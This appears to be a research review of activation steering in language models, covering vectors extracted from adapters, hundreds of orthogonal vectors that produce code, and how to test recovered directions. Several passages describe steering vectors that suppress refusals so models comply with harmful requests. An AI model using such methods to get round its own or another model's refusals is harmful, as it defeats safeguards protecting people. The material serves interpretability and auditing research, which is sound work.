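$$\mathcal L=-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}+\beta\,\mathrm{NLL},\qquad \alpha=1.1,\quad \beta=0.3$$

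KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between the original model's probabilities $P$ and the fine-tuned model's probabilities $Q$, and is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. The minus sign means that training increases the difference.

In an early attempt with only this term, the model produced gibberish, because spreading probability over many tokens is an easy way to differ from the original. The second term discourages this by sampling a token from $Q$ and adding the negative logarithm of its probability to the loss. If $Q$ gives four tokens equal probability, this term is 1.39. If one token has a probability of 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, it averages 0.17. With both terms, the easiest way to lower the loss is to be confident about something that the original model would not have written.

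Training took one pass through 384 prompts, with up to 128 generated tokens each. The prompts described scenes such as drunk friends talking at three in the morning or comments on an anonymous forum, and the experimenter chose them to draw the model away from its usual role as an assistant. The prompts don't specify a behaviour, but they favour changes in conversational tone. The loss also favours these changes, because tone can alter nearly every token of a reply. Nothing in the loss encourages the 20 runs to differ, so they can converge on the same behaviour.

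To turn each set of adapters into steering vectors, the experimenter ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and averaged the difference in activations at each layer:

$$\mathbf v_\ell=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\mathbf h_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(x_i)-\mathbf h_\ell^{\text{original}}(x_i)\big)$$

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) extracts its vectors in the same way, but from adapters trained on a chosen dataset.

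### Five matches out of twenty

Next, the experimenter checked whether the vectors had the same effect as the adapters. Both versions of the model answered 96 prompts that were not in the adapters' training data. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared their answers with the original model's and described how the behaviour had changed. It read the answers in random batches and wrote six summaries for the adapters and six for the vectors.

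The score for each run comes from the cosine similarities between these summaries. Since a run can change several things at once, an algorithm first pairs the summaries to make the total similarity as high as possible. For example, if each side had one summary describing more questions and one describing a warmer tone, but in opposite orders, comparing them in order would give a low score. The best pairing would match questions with questions and tone with tone. The post calls the normalised total the linearity score.

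The 20 scores ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86, and the post describes the top five as strong matches. Three of these cleanly controlled one behaviour each: asking follow-up questions, preaching and showing empathy. Another made the model present itself as an AI more often. The fifth added a third character to conversations, but subtracting it produced alliterative, poetic text. The experimenter suspects that this vector combines two directions, which would be unsurprising because the loss has no term for separating behaviours.

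The evidence for the follow-up questions is the easiest to check because the experimenter counted question marks instead of relying on a language model's judgment. The steered model's answers contained more question marks than the original's at strength 1, and the count rose with strength. It dropped at strength 7, where the answers sometimes strung questions together without question marks. For empathy and preaching, Gemini rated the original model's answers higher in a blind comparison once the strength exceeded 4, as the steered answers deteriorated.

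The figure of five in 20 is much less reliable, because the five are simply the top of a ranking. Even if the cut-off were meaningful, a sample of 20 would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 47 per cent. The post doesn't compare the summaries for one run's adapters with those for another run's vectors, so it is unclear what score two unrelated behaviours would get. Summaries of chatbot replies may resemble one another whatever they describe. The vectors also came from activations on both the training and test prompts, which shared scenarios. The post has not been peer reviewed, and all its results come from one model.

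### The rude adapter

One run made the model brash and rude on almost every prompt. The vector extracted from that run scored 0.80 but did not reproduce the rudeness, so a vector can score fairly high and still fail. The result also suggests that some behaviours that small weight changes can produce may not correspond to a single direction.

One possible cause is averaging, which loses effects that vary with the input, as it would for gradient atoms. If an adapter adds $(3,1)$ to the activations on half the prompts and $(-3,1)$ on the other half, the average is only $(0,1)$. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) identifies two sources of error in turning an adapter into a fixed vector. The adapter's effect may depend on the input, and it may not grow in proportion to the adapter's strength. The forum experiment measured the averaged difference at full strength, which reduces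 the second error but not the first. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves that fine-tuning and steering can express different functions.

Larger experiments suggest that fixed vectors can often replace adapters. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that generalise surprisingly far from hints scattered through their fine-tuning data. In many cases, LoRA fine-tuning essentially added a constant steering vector. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, split the effect of trained adapters into an average shared by all inputs and a remainder that varies with the input. They then kept only the average and measured how much of the adapters' improvement survived in 18 models:

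| What the adapters learned | Improvement kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Traits, such as a persona, language or format | 88 |
| Transformations, such as returning the last word | 92 |
| Arbitrary maps, such as a letter cipher | 74 |

The transformations are closest to function vectors. The model could already apply these rules, so the adapters only had to trigger them. The model had to learn the arbitrary maps during fine-tuning, and the average kept the least on those. Since rudeness is a trait, these figures make it less likely that fixed vectors couldn't reproduce the rude adapter's effect. But Gröger and colleagues use a separate vector for every adapted weight matrix, so their result doesn't show that one vector at one layer would be enough.

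The extraction method may also have been at fault, since averaging activation differences gives only one candidate direction and a better one may exist. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also tries taking the main direction of variation in the differences and training a vector directly. Gröger and colleagues trained one vector per layer from scratch, and across 17 tasks these matched LoRA's accuracy (74.6 per cent against 74.5). Training a vector directly on the rude model's replies, first at one layer and then at several, would be a fairer test of whether that behaviour has a direction. The forum post doesn't report trying this.

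## The 800 orthogonal vectors that all produce code

The rude adapter suggested that some behaviours may have no single direction, but others have many. In July 2024, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner started with one steering vector that made a small chat model answer in code, and found more than 800 others with the same effect, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Counting each vector as a separate function would put more than 800 entries for "write code" in a list of what the model can do.

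### Training vectors to imitate another vector

The model was Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. The starting vector $\theta$ came from Mack and Turner's search for vectors that change later layers. It had a norm of 7, and the experimenters added it at layer 8. Instead of a large change at the target layer, the new search looks for a vector that reproduces the effect of $\theta$ there. Let $\bar Z(\theta)$ be the layer-16 activation, averaged over the tokens of one prompt, when $\theta$ is present. The $k$-th new vector $\phi_k$ minimises

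$$\big\|\bar Z(\phi_k)-\bar Z(\theta)\big\|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \phi_k\perp\theta,\ \phi_1,\dots,\phi_{k-1}$$

After each gradient step, the experimenters removed any part of $\phi_k$ that lay along $\theta$ or an earlier vector. They did not limit the norm of $\phi_k$.

The search generated 1,558 of a possible 2,048 vectors before they began shrinking to zero. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner then read the model's responses to a harmful request that it normally refuses. With $\theta$, the model wrote a Python class named after the thing in the request and gave no instructions. The new vectors had these effects:

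| Position in the sequence | Typical output |
|---|---|
| 1 to about 893 | Code, mostly in Python but sometimes in another language |
| About 894 to 1,031 | Less reliable, such as a refusal followed by an outline of some code |
| About 1,032 to 1,299 | Mostly compliance with the request or a refusal |
| From about 1,300 | Mostly refusals |

They also compared the next-token probabilities under each new vector with those under $\theta$, at the last token of the same prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence stays close to zero until about vector 700, then swings between low and high values, and finally stays high. They suspect that where the divergence swings, gradient descent sometimes missed a coding vector it could have found. The figure of 800 therefore comes mainly from reading the outputs for one prompt, although they report that the vectors also produce code on other prompts.

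They repeated the search from three other vectors. One made the model respond as if it were an alien species, one made it write a science or mathematics problem, and one stopped it from refusing. The divergence curve for the third resembled the curve for code, with hundreds of values near zero, while the other two curves had far fewer. But after reading more of the outputs, Goldman-Wetzler reported that these behaviours also seemed to have about 800 vectors each, so the curves had been somewhat misleading.

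### Longer vectors and failed averages

The new coding vectors had norms of about 20, nearly three times the norm of the original. When the experimenters scaled some of them down to a norm of 7, the model refused as usual. The search didn't penalize large norms, so the vectors may not need norms as large as 20 to produce code.

Averaging also seemed to destroy the effect. The model refused with the average of the first 20 vectors and complied with the average of the first three. With the average of the first two, it wrote code on some runs and refused on others. A reader pointed out that averaging shortens orthogonal vectors. If $n$ orthogonal vectors each have norm $a$, their average has norm $a/\sqrt n$. For $a=20$, this gives 14.1 for two vectors, 11.5 for three and 4.5 for 20, well below the norm at which single vectors had already failed.

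Goldman-Wetzler then multiplied the averages by $\sqrt n$ to restore their length, and the averaged coding vectors worked again. Rescaling worked less well for the other behaviours. With the rescaled averages of the alien vectors, the model kept the style but wrote less about the subject of the request. The averages for science problems sometimes made the model comply with the harmful request, and those for compliance sometimes made it tell a story.

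### Different at one layer, similar at a later one

Another reader steered the model with the coding vectors on a question about feeding a cat and compared the activations at layer 16. The activations had high cosine similarities with one another, unlike those produced by random steering vectors. This is partly because the training rewards a match at layer 16. But the training used a different prompt, so the result shows that the vectors share an effect beyond the training prompt.

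Different vectors can also produce the same behaviour when they are trained without an orthogonality constraint. In their work on models that generalise from scattered hints, Wang and colleagues trained vectors that made a codename stand for a function such as dividing by four. Five vectors trained for the same function with different random seeds had low cosine similarity with one another. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a steering vector at each layer of a mathematics model to improve its reasoning. All the vectors except the one at the last layer shifted the final activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 between any two shifts.

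Low cosine similarity between two steering vectors is less surprising when they come from different layers, because layers may represent the same thing along different directions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors for the same cue computed from different datasets, and the one that aligns with none of the others comes from a much earlier layer. The coding vectors all act at layer 8, so this explanation doesn't apply to them. Even within one layer, orthogonal directions can influence each other's effects in later layers, as *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found for refusal.

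### Redundant storage or artefacts

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner offered two explanations and said they were still confused. One is that the model stores common concepts redundantly. Concepts interfere with one another when their directions overlap, so a model that must combine "code" with many other concepts might keep several directions for it and use whichever interferes least. If so, common concepts should have more vectors than rare ones. The later reading of the outputs did not support this prediction, because it found about 800 vectors for both code and alien species. The divergence curves had seemed to confirm it, because code had many more near-zero values. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner also doubted that a model would need 800 copies of anything.

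A variant suggested in the comments is that each vector promotes a different code-related token, and the model then continues writing code. This fits poorly with the low divergences, because vectors that promote different tokens should produce different next-token probabilities.

The other explanation is that the vectors are artefacts that push the activations to places ordinary text never reaches. Their large norms fit this, and so does the search method, which had hundreds of free parameters for each vector and only had to match one averaged activation. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner doubted this explanation because the vectors work on prompts that the search didn't use, which is still a good reason. They also expected artefacts to be equally common for every behaviour, but the divergence curves differed. The later reading of the outputs undermines that second argument.

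They proposed letting the model write a lot of code without steering and checking whether the activations contain the vectors, but they do not report running this test. The result would need careful reading, because the squared components of an activation along 800 orthogonal directions can't add up to more than its squared norm. If a single activation contained all 800 equally, each component would be at most 3.5 per cent of its norm. If storage were redundant, we would instead expect different vectors to appear strongly in different passages of code.

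### One direction shared by all of them

Several readers preferred a third explanation, in which the model has one true direction for code and every vector contains a little of it. Orthogonal vectors can do this. Suppose that a model has four dimensions and only the first coordinate makes it write code. The vectors

$$(1,1,1,1),\quad(1,1,-1,-1),\quad(1,-1,1,-1),\quad(1,-1,-1,1)$$

are mutually orthogonal, yet they all have a first coordinate of 1 and would work equally well. Their other coordinates cancel the overlap. The cost is extra length, because each vector has norm 2 and the useful direction alone would have needed only 1.

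For any unit vector $d$ and mutually orthogonal unit vectors $u_1,\dots,u_m$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\langle u_i,d\rangle^2\le 1$$

because the left side is the squared length of the part of $d$ that the $u_i$ can reproduce. If 800 vectors have equal cosine similarities with $d$, each squared value is at most $1/800$, so each cosine is at most 0.035. That is an angle of 88 degrees. At norm 20, such a vector has a component of about 0.7 along $d$. One reader had first suggested a cosine of 0.3, but then only 11 exactly orthogonal vectors would fit.

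Even a component of 0.7 in a vector of norm 20 might be enough if most of the remainder has little effect on the model. One commenter found that uniformly random directions affect GPT-2 much less than random directions drawn to match the variation of real activations, which suggests that many directions have little effect. The explanation also accounts for the norms. With a norm of 7, the original vector would need a cosine of only 0.1 to have the same component, and vectors with smaller cosines would need to be longer.

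Two calculations make the simplest version of this idea hard to believe. First, a random vector of norm 20 in 2,048 dimensions typically has a component of $20/\sqrt{2048}=0.44$, positive or negative, along any given direction. About one in 18 would have a component above +0.7. If a component that large were enough to make the model write code, random vectors of this norm would often do so. No one in the discussion reports that they do, and the reader who proposed the explanation also wondered whether it proved too much.

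The second calculation uses the failed average to show that the component along $d$ can't be the only thing that matters. If 20 vectors each have a component of 0.7 along $d$, so does their plain average, and it contains much less of everything else. It should work at least as well as any one of them, but the model refused when given it. The success of the rescaled averages is weaker evidence because it has two possible explanations. At norm 20, the average of 20 vectors would have a component of about 3.2 along $d$, which could be why it works, but redundant storage might also let a mixture of coding vectors work.

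A modified version of this explanation could still be true. Activations sit in stable regions where small pushes have little effect, so a vector might need a large norm to move an activation out of its region, but only a small component along $d$ to determine where it ends up. "Code" could also occupy several dimensions. With ten, the squared components of the unit vectors in that space could sum to as much as 10, so each of 800 vectors could have a component of 2.2 there at norm 20.

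Averaging more of the vectors could settle much of this. If they share one direction, $d$, adding more vectors should bring the average closer to it, and if their cosines with $d$ were as large as possible, the average of all 800 would point exactly along $d$. The norm needed to produce code should then fall as more vectors are averaged. The discussion includes results only for averages rescaled to the usual norm.

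### More than 200 directions for one concept

Mack's work on deep causal transcoding led to a similar claim that Qwen1.5-7B-Chat has more than 200 directions meaning "this request is harmless". The exponential version found 512 vectors from eight harmful requests, and 240 of them scored above 5 on the measure of how much the model preferred "Sure" to "Sorry". Mack chose the threshold arbitrarily. The 240 vectors were linearly independent and had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.36.

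Linear independence means that no vector in the set is a weighted sum of the others. This is a weak condition. The vectors $(1,\,0.01)$ and $(1,\,-0.01)$ are linearly independent even though they are nearly identical. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, adding a little random noise to 240 copies of one vector would almost always make them independent.

Mack also reported a condition number of about 38. This is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix of vectors, and it becomes infinite when the vectors stop being independent. Mack took the figure as evidence that the vectors don't lie in a smaller subspace, but by this measure 240 noisy copies of a single direction would look more independent than the real vectors do. If each vector had a cosine similarity of 0.6 with one true direction and was otherwise random, any two would have a similarity of about $0.6^2=0.36$,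 as Mack found, and the condition number would be about 15. The real similarities vary more than this model predicts, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the vectors probably have some further structure, such as several groups.

Averaging gives more useful evidence. Mack compared the individual vectors with their average and with their main singular direction, first adding each one to the residual stream and then ablating it. Higher scores mean a stronger preference for "Sure":

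| Intervention | Individual vectors, average score | Best individual vector | Average of the vectors | Main singular direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 7.85 | 14.19 | 9.80 | 10.31 |
| Ablating | −2.39 | 5.94 | 7.30 | 6.78 |

If the vectors were only noisy copies of one true direction, their average should work better than any of them. It did when Mack ablated it, but not when Mack added it. Mack suggests that the model normally uses one primary direction to recognise harmful requests, and that many secondary directions can also stop refusals when added. But the average could do worse when added even if the vectors were noisy copies, because the best of 240 scores is partly luck, and a purer vector at the same norm might push too far along the true direction.

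Mack considers the question open. One could look for meaningful differences among the vectors. If some responded to weapons and others to fraud, they would be narrower versions of a broad concept. The training method also orthogonalises all 512 vectors in every round, which may force it to find the same behaviour many times in slightly different forms when eight similar prompts have only one prominent behaviour.

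### A proof that steering vectors are not unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general claim. They argue that the effects of a steering vector can never determine its direction without further assumptions. Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian from a layer's activation on prompt $x$ to the logits, the scores the model gives to each possible next token. If $J(x)\,v_0=0$ for every prompt, then

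$$J(x)(v+v_0)=J(x)\,v$$

so $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect to a first approximation. The directions that $J$ maps to zero are its null space. If there is even one, infinitely many vectors are equivalent to $v$, and testing more prompts can't separate them.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that some direction has no effect on any prompt. The vocabulary is larger than the residual stream, so such a direction may not exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the null space from how real activations vary. In the middle layer, activations varied appreciably in 59 of 4,096 dimensions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 127 of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They treat the remaining dimensions as having no effect. (They put the null space at 86 to 94 per cent of all dimensions over three layers, but their formula gives 93 to 99.) But variation in natural activations doesn't measure what later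 layers respond to. Mack and Turner's planted behaviours show that a direction can have a dramatic effect even if ordinary text rarely activates it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check their estimate against the Jacobian.

Even with a large null space, the proof shows less about multiple directions than it seems to, because all the equivalent vectors have the same component outside the null space, and this component produces the whole effect. Taking the shortest vector would make the choice unique. The null-space argument is therefore a general form of the shared-direction explanation for the coding vectors, and the failed average is evidence against both. If 20 vectors are equivalent under $J$, so is their average, but the average of the first 20 coding vectors did not produce code. The linear approximation breaks down at these norms.

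Venkatesh and Kurapath also list assumptions that would make the direction recoverable, including statistically independent traits, a vector with few non-zero entries, and consistent relations between layers. Goyal and colleagues' contrastive constraint adds an assumption for the same purpose.

### What an added orthogonal vector can test

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each one, they computed a steering vector $v$ from contrasting prompts, then added a random vector orthogonal to it. They scored the resulting text for the trait and measured the difference with Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

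The abstract calls the effect sizes negligible. In a comparison across three kinds of prompt, most were small, but those for truthfulness and agreeableness reached a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.7. The paper attributes the high values to noisy classifiers, but noise widens the spread of the scores, which should usually make $d$ smaller.

The larger problem is that the modified vector still contains all of $v$. The added vector has length 1, so if $v$ has length 10, the addition turns it by less than 6 degrees. A small difference in the trait score then shows only that steering tolerates a little noise, not that a quite different vector would work. The coding vectors are a much harder test, because none of them has any component along the original.

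An appendix to the paper uses an added orthogonal vector as long as $v$ and measures the distance between logits. The table gives these distances, together with a prediction explained below it:

| Model and trait | $v$ against no steering | $v$ plus orthogonal vector, against $v$ | Random vector alone, against $v$ | Predicted value for the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 44 | 41 | 58 | 60 |
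| Qwen, sentiment | 68 | 63 | 86 | 92 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 166 | 164 |
| Qwen, politeness | 53 | 53 | 73 | 75 |
| Qwen, agreeableness | 76 | 65 | 97 | 100 |
| Llama, formality | 119 | 64 | 137 | 135 |
| Llama, sentiment | 88 | 62 | 101 | 107 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206 | 121 | 227 | 239 |
| Llama, politeness | 117 | 99 | 144 | 153 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 120 | 85 | 128 | 147 |

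Adding an orthogonal vector always changes the logits less than replacing $v$ with a random vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this to confirm that the steered outputs are equivalent. But replacing $v$ both removes its effect and adds that of the random vector. If these effects are roughly perpendicular, their sizes combine by Pythagoras's theorem. For formality in Qwen, this gives $\sqrt{44^2+41^2}=60$, close to the measured 58. The same calculation comes within about 15 per cent of every other measurement, without assuming anything about a null space.

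The paper defines equivalent vectors as ones that produce identical outputs. In Qwen, however, the added vector changes the logits about as much as $v$ itself does, so the outputs are far from identical. The paper explains the stable trait scores by proposing that the extra changes are scattered across the vocabulary and don't push the trait in a consistent direction. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the vectors share one useful component and differ in their side effects.

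The paper's best evidence is a pair of vectors that had similar effects despite a cosine similarity of −0.54, an angle of 123 degrees, so neither is a slightly altered copy of the other. They can still share a useful direction, because each has a cosine similarity of 0.48 with the direction halfway between them. Steering with that direction alone would test whether it produces the effect.

The orthogonal part may also do harm on some prompts. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a steering vector into a part that points from the current activation towards one that expresses the target concept, and a part orthogonal to the first. In their account, the orthogonal part can help or block the concept, depending on its direction and on the prompt. They tested the idea on 100 concepts and argue that the size of the orthogonal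 part is predictable but its effect on a particular prompt is not. If they are right, two vectors with the same average trait score could succeed on different prompts, and comparing averages would miss the difference.

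## How recovered directions are tested

Two steering vectors can have the same average effect and still succeed on different prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis by Joschka Braun, measured how often this happens. Braun made vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat from contrasting answers to two-choice questions, using seven styles of training prompt. No style was clearly best. For many pairs of styles, the behaviours that were easy to steer with one were also easy to steer with the other, with correlations above 0.8. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. On about a third of the questions, steering made the desired answer less likely.

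An average score therefore leaves open what a vector does, and researchers use several other tests to narrow it down.

### New prompts

The most basic test adds the vector to prompts that weren't used to find it. Success shows that the vector does more than reproduce one piece of text, and the more the new prompts differ from the original ones, the stronger the evidence that its effect is general. Mack and Turner tested their arithmetic vector on problems with new numbers but the same layout, so its effect might depend on the layout. *Power Steering* tested a similar vector on other kinds of problem and found that it lowered accuracy on hard word problems.

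For a function vector, the new prompts should also require different answers, and only the right answer should count. The GPT-2 small vector that always named a capital, but almost never the right one, would pass a looser test. It also helps to report how often the vector pushes the model the wrong way, which ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across Braun's 36 behaviours.

### Random vectors of the same norm

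A long enough vector in almost any direction will change a model's output, so experimenters need to compare their vectors with random ones of the same norm. If the recovered vector changes the output and the random ones don't, its direction matters, not only its size. Mack and Turner relied on impressions for this comparison, without counts. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the model uses the direction in normal operation.

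The control should also be chosen from the same number of candidates. An experimenter who picks the best of 512 trained vectors should compare it with the best of 512 random ones, not with their average.

Norms can also distort comparisons between methods. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared four ways of making a vector from contrasting answers. Mean accuracy over seven behaviours was 75 per cent for the average difference between the two sets of activations, 57 per cent for a classifier's weights, and about 53 per cent for two methods based on principal components, the directions along which data vary most. Im and Li multiplied each vector by whichever of six strengths between 0.5 and 3 worked best. But they had scaled the principal components to a norm of 1, so those vectors never had a norm above 3, while the average difference kept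 its original norm. Some of the gap in accuracy may therefore come from the vectors' norms rather than their directions.

### Adding and ablating

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour. Ablating it tests whether the behaviour needs it. If $\hat{\mathbf u}$ is the direction and $\mathbf h$ the activation, ablation replaces $\mathbf h$ with

$$\mathbf h-\langle\mathbf h,\hat{\mathbf u}\rangle\,\hat{\mathbf u}$$

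which leaves no component along $\hat{\mathbf u}$. The two tests can disagree. Suppose that either of two directions can trigger a behaviour. Adding one of them works, but ablating it changes nothing if the other is still active. If the behaviour needs both directions, ablating one stops it, but adding one to a neutral prompt does nothing. Mack's refusal vectors for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat resemble the first case, because a typical vector stopped refusals when Mack added it but not when Mack ablated it.

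Ablation can also damage the model in general, so experimenters should test unrelated tasks too. Random directions are a poor control because they carry so little of an activation's length that removing one hardly changes anything. A fairer control removes about as much of the activation as ablating the tested direction does. Hoang and colleagues came close to this by removing other features with similar activation.

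When Mack and Turner subtracted one of the vectors that weakened refusals when added, Qwen-14B-Chat refused to explain how to tie shoes. This shows that later layers respond to the vector whether it is added or subtracted, but not that ordinary refusals depend on it, because subtraction can push an activation past its normal range in the opposite direction.

### Presence in ordinary activations

If the model uses a direction for a task, its unsteered activations should have a larger component along that direction when it does the task. One measure of the difference is the discriminability index

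$$d'=\frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\sigma_+$ are the average and standard deviation of the component on prompts with the behaviour, and $\mu_-$ and $\sigma_-$ are the same on prompts without it. With two normal distributions of equal width, a $d'$ of 4 puts only about 2 per cent of each group on the wrong side of the midpoint. A $d'$ of 1 puts 31 per cent there.

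Braun found that behaviours with a higher $d'$ along the steering vector were easier to steer, so a direction's presence in ordinary activations has some practical relevance. But a direction can distinguish two kinds of prompt even if no later layer uses it. *Power Steering* found its arithmetic direction in ordinary activations, and ablating that direction on ordinary arithmetic prompts would test whether the model depends on it.

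Mack and Turner suggest using this test after a model is released. Auditors would store a large set of learned vectors, watch for activations that resemble one of them, and then investigate the behaviour that vector produces. A match would be a warning if ordinary text never activates the vector.

### Behaviours planted in advance

The tests so far start from a direction that a search has found, so they can't reveal what the search missed. Planted behaviours can, because the experimenter knows in advance what the search should find. Mack and Turner's search found the cheese response but missed the wrong addition, and this miss was detectable only because the wrong addition had been planted.

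*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* uses a model trained to describe a secret word without saying it. The word doesn't appear in the training data or the prompt, so an investigator can't find it by searching them, but can easily check a guess.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, and the password lock probably was. Knowing the target can also influence which settings researchers choose. In a stricter test, one team would plant several functions of different strengths, and a second team would search for them using settings fixed in advance, without knowing how many there were.

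### Names from a language model

When nobody knows what a vector does, someone has to read the steered outputs and describe the change. A language model can do this for thousands of vectors, but it will usually report some difference between any two sets of answers. Its descriptions therefore need a baseline, which the forum experiment with 20 adapters lacked.

In a matching test, a judge would receive a description and the outputs of all 20 vectors, then try to pick the vector that the description came from. Random guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time.

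Functions allow a stricter check because a function's name implies particular answers. If the judge labels a vector "antonyms", adding it to a prompt with "fast" should produce "slow". The experimenter can test this on many new words by comparing strings, without asking the judge again.

### The best of 512 candidates

Luck can add a great deal to the score of the best candidate. Suppose that an experimenter has 512 vectors, each of which changes the model's answers at random without improving them. The test is 100 two-choice questions, and the model is right half the time. Luck gives the scores a standard deviation of

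$$\sqrt{100\times0.5\times0.5}=5$$

points. If the vectors' scores are independent, the probability that all 512 stay within $z$ standard deviations above the average is approximately $\Phi(z)^{512}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. For $z=3$, this is $0.99865^{512}$, or about 0.50. The best of 512 useless vectors therefore has an even chance of scoring about 65 or more. That score would be good evidence for a vector chosen in advance, but here it is what chance predicts.

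Luck inflates the winner's score even when some vectors work. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation due to luck, $\tau$ the standard deviation of the vectors' real accuracies, and $m$ their average. If both are roughly normal, the best estimate of the real accuracy of a vector that scored $s$ is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-m)$$

With $m=50$ and both standard deviations equal to 5, the top score among 512 vectors would be about 71, but that vector's real accuracy would be about 61.

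The best of *Power Steering*'s 378 layer pairs would score almost three standard deviations above average by luck alone if the pairs were independent. Testing a winner on new questions, as Mack did, removes the bias from picking the best. Im and Li likewise chose the strength of each vector on one set of questions and reported accuracy on another. The new questions must not be used to make any choice, including the layer, the sign and the norm.

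Candidates often resemble one another. The 240 vectors that stopped refusals in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat amount to far fewer than 240 independent attempts, so the inflation should be smaller than these calculations suggest. Retesting removes the need to estimate how much smaller.

### How reliable is a labelled function vector?

An obvious test for a function vector found without labels is to compare it with the labelled vector for the same task. Comparing their directions isn't enough, because Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found that orthogonal vectors can have very similar effects. Even labelled vectors for one behaviour can point in different directions. Braun's seven prompt styles gave vectors with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Comparing how the vectors change the model's answers or a later layer makes more sense, but only if the labelled vector works.

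Often it doesn't. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors and Hendel and colleagues' task vectors in up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and eight kinds of translation. They first used settings close to Todd and colleagues' defaults, then searched over eight numbers of heads and eight strengths, always taking the best layer. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the accuracy with five examples in the prompt:

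| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vectors, default (%) | Function vectors, after search (%) | Task vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 47 | 76 | 69 |
| Three-quarters | 37 | 68 | 54 |
| 90 per cent | 20 | 52 | 35 |
| All | 12 | 28 | 16 |

These figures are generous because each is the best score from a search over many settings. For a model with 32 layers, the full search covers $32\times8\times8=2{,}048$ settings, each scored on 50 test words. If the settings were independent and all had a real accuracy of 50 per cent, the best would typically score about 74 per cent. Real settings are far from independent, so luck should matter much less, but it may still explain part of the gain from the search. Luck can't explain the failures, since nearly a quarter of combinations fell short of half the five-example accuracy even at their best setting.

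The failures don't follow a simple rule. Translating from English was hard in many models and usually needed 64 or 128 heads, while other tasks needed few. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, which is half of the model's heads. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few heads carry the task. Training a model to follow instructions made function vectors work better on average, but made task vectors work worse. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures and found no feature that explained the differences.

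A weak function vector could mean that the model has no single direction for the task, or that averaging head outputs is a poor way to find one. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, help distinguish these possibilities. They kept the model fixed and trained a vector by gradient descent to make the correct answers more probable. In Llama 3.1 8B, they added each vector at layer 16 of 32 and averaged accuracy over seven tasks. Trained vectors scored 83.5 per cent, while function vectors scored 37.3 and task vectors taken from the residual stream scored 37.8. Eight examples in the prompt gave slightly under 80. So effective directions existed that the standard methods had not found.

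A trained vector may work differently from the model's own mechanism. Yang and colleagues' trained vectors also had a clear effect in late layers, where extracted vectors usually fail. The late vectors decoded into words related to the task, while the early ones decoded into unrelated words. Four of the seven tasks have a few fixed answers, such as "positive" and "negative". On these tasks, a late vector could help just by promoting the allowed answers after the model has worked out which one fits.

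A transfer test supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues trained a vector on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and added it when the model did the other six tasks. The model scored 46 per cent on RTE, which asks the same kind of question and also has "true" and "false" as answers, and at most 1.3 per cent on each of the other five. Guessing between two equally common answers would give 50 per cent. The vector seems to have transferred the answer format but not the ability to choose the right answer.

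Trained vectors are therefore better for testing whether any single direction can work than for finding which direction the model normally uses. When Yang and colleagues trained a vector five times for each task, the five pointed in similar directions. Wang and colleagues had found low similarity between vectors trained with different random seeds, so this consistency may depend on the task or the training set-up.

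Braun looked for signs that a steering vector will be unreliable. Each pair of contrasting answers gives one difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If the differences are $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, the average is $(3,0)$, and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If they are $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$, the average is $(1,0)$ and the similarity is 0.32. Behaviours with higher similarity were easier to steer, and steering moved fewer of their questions the wrong way. The share that moved the wrong way was 9.5 to 22.5 per cent for the six easiest behaviours, depending on the prompt style, and around half for the six hardest.

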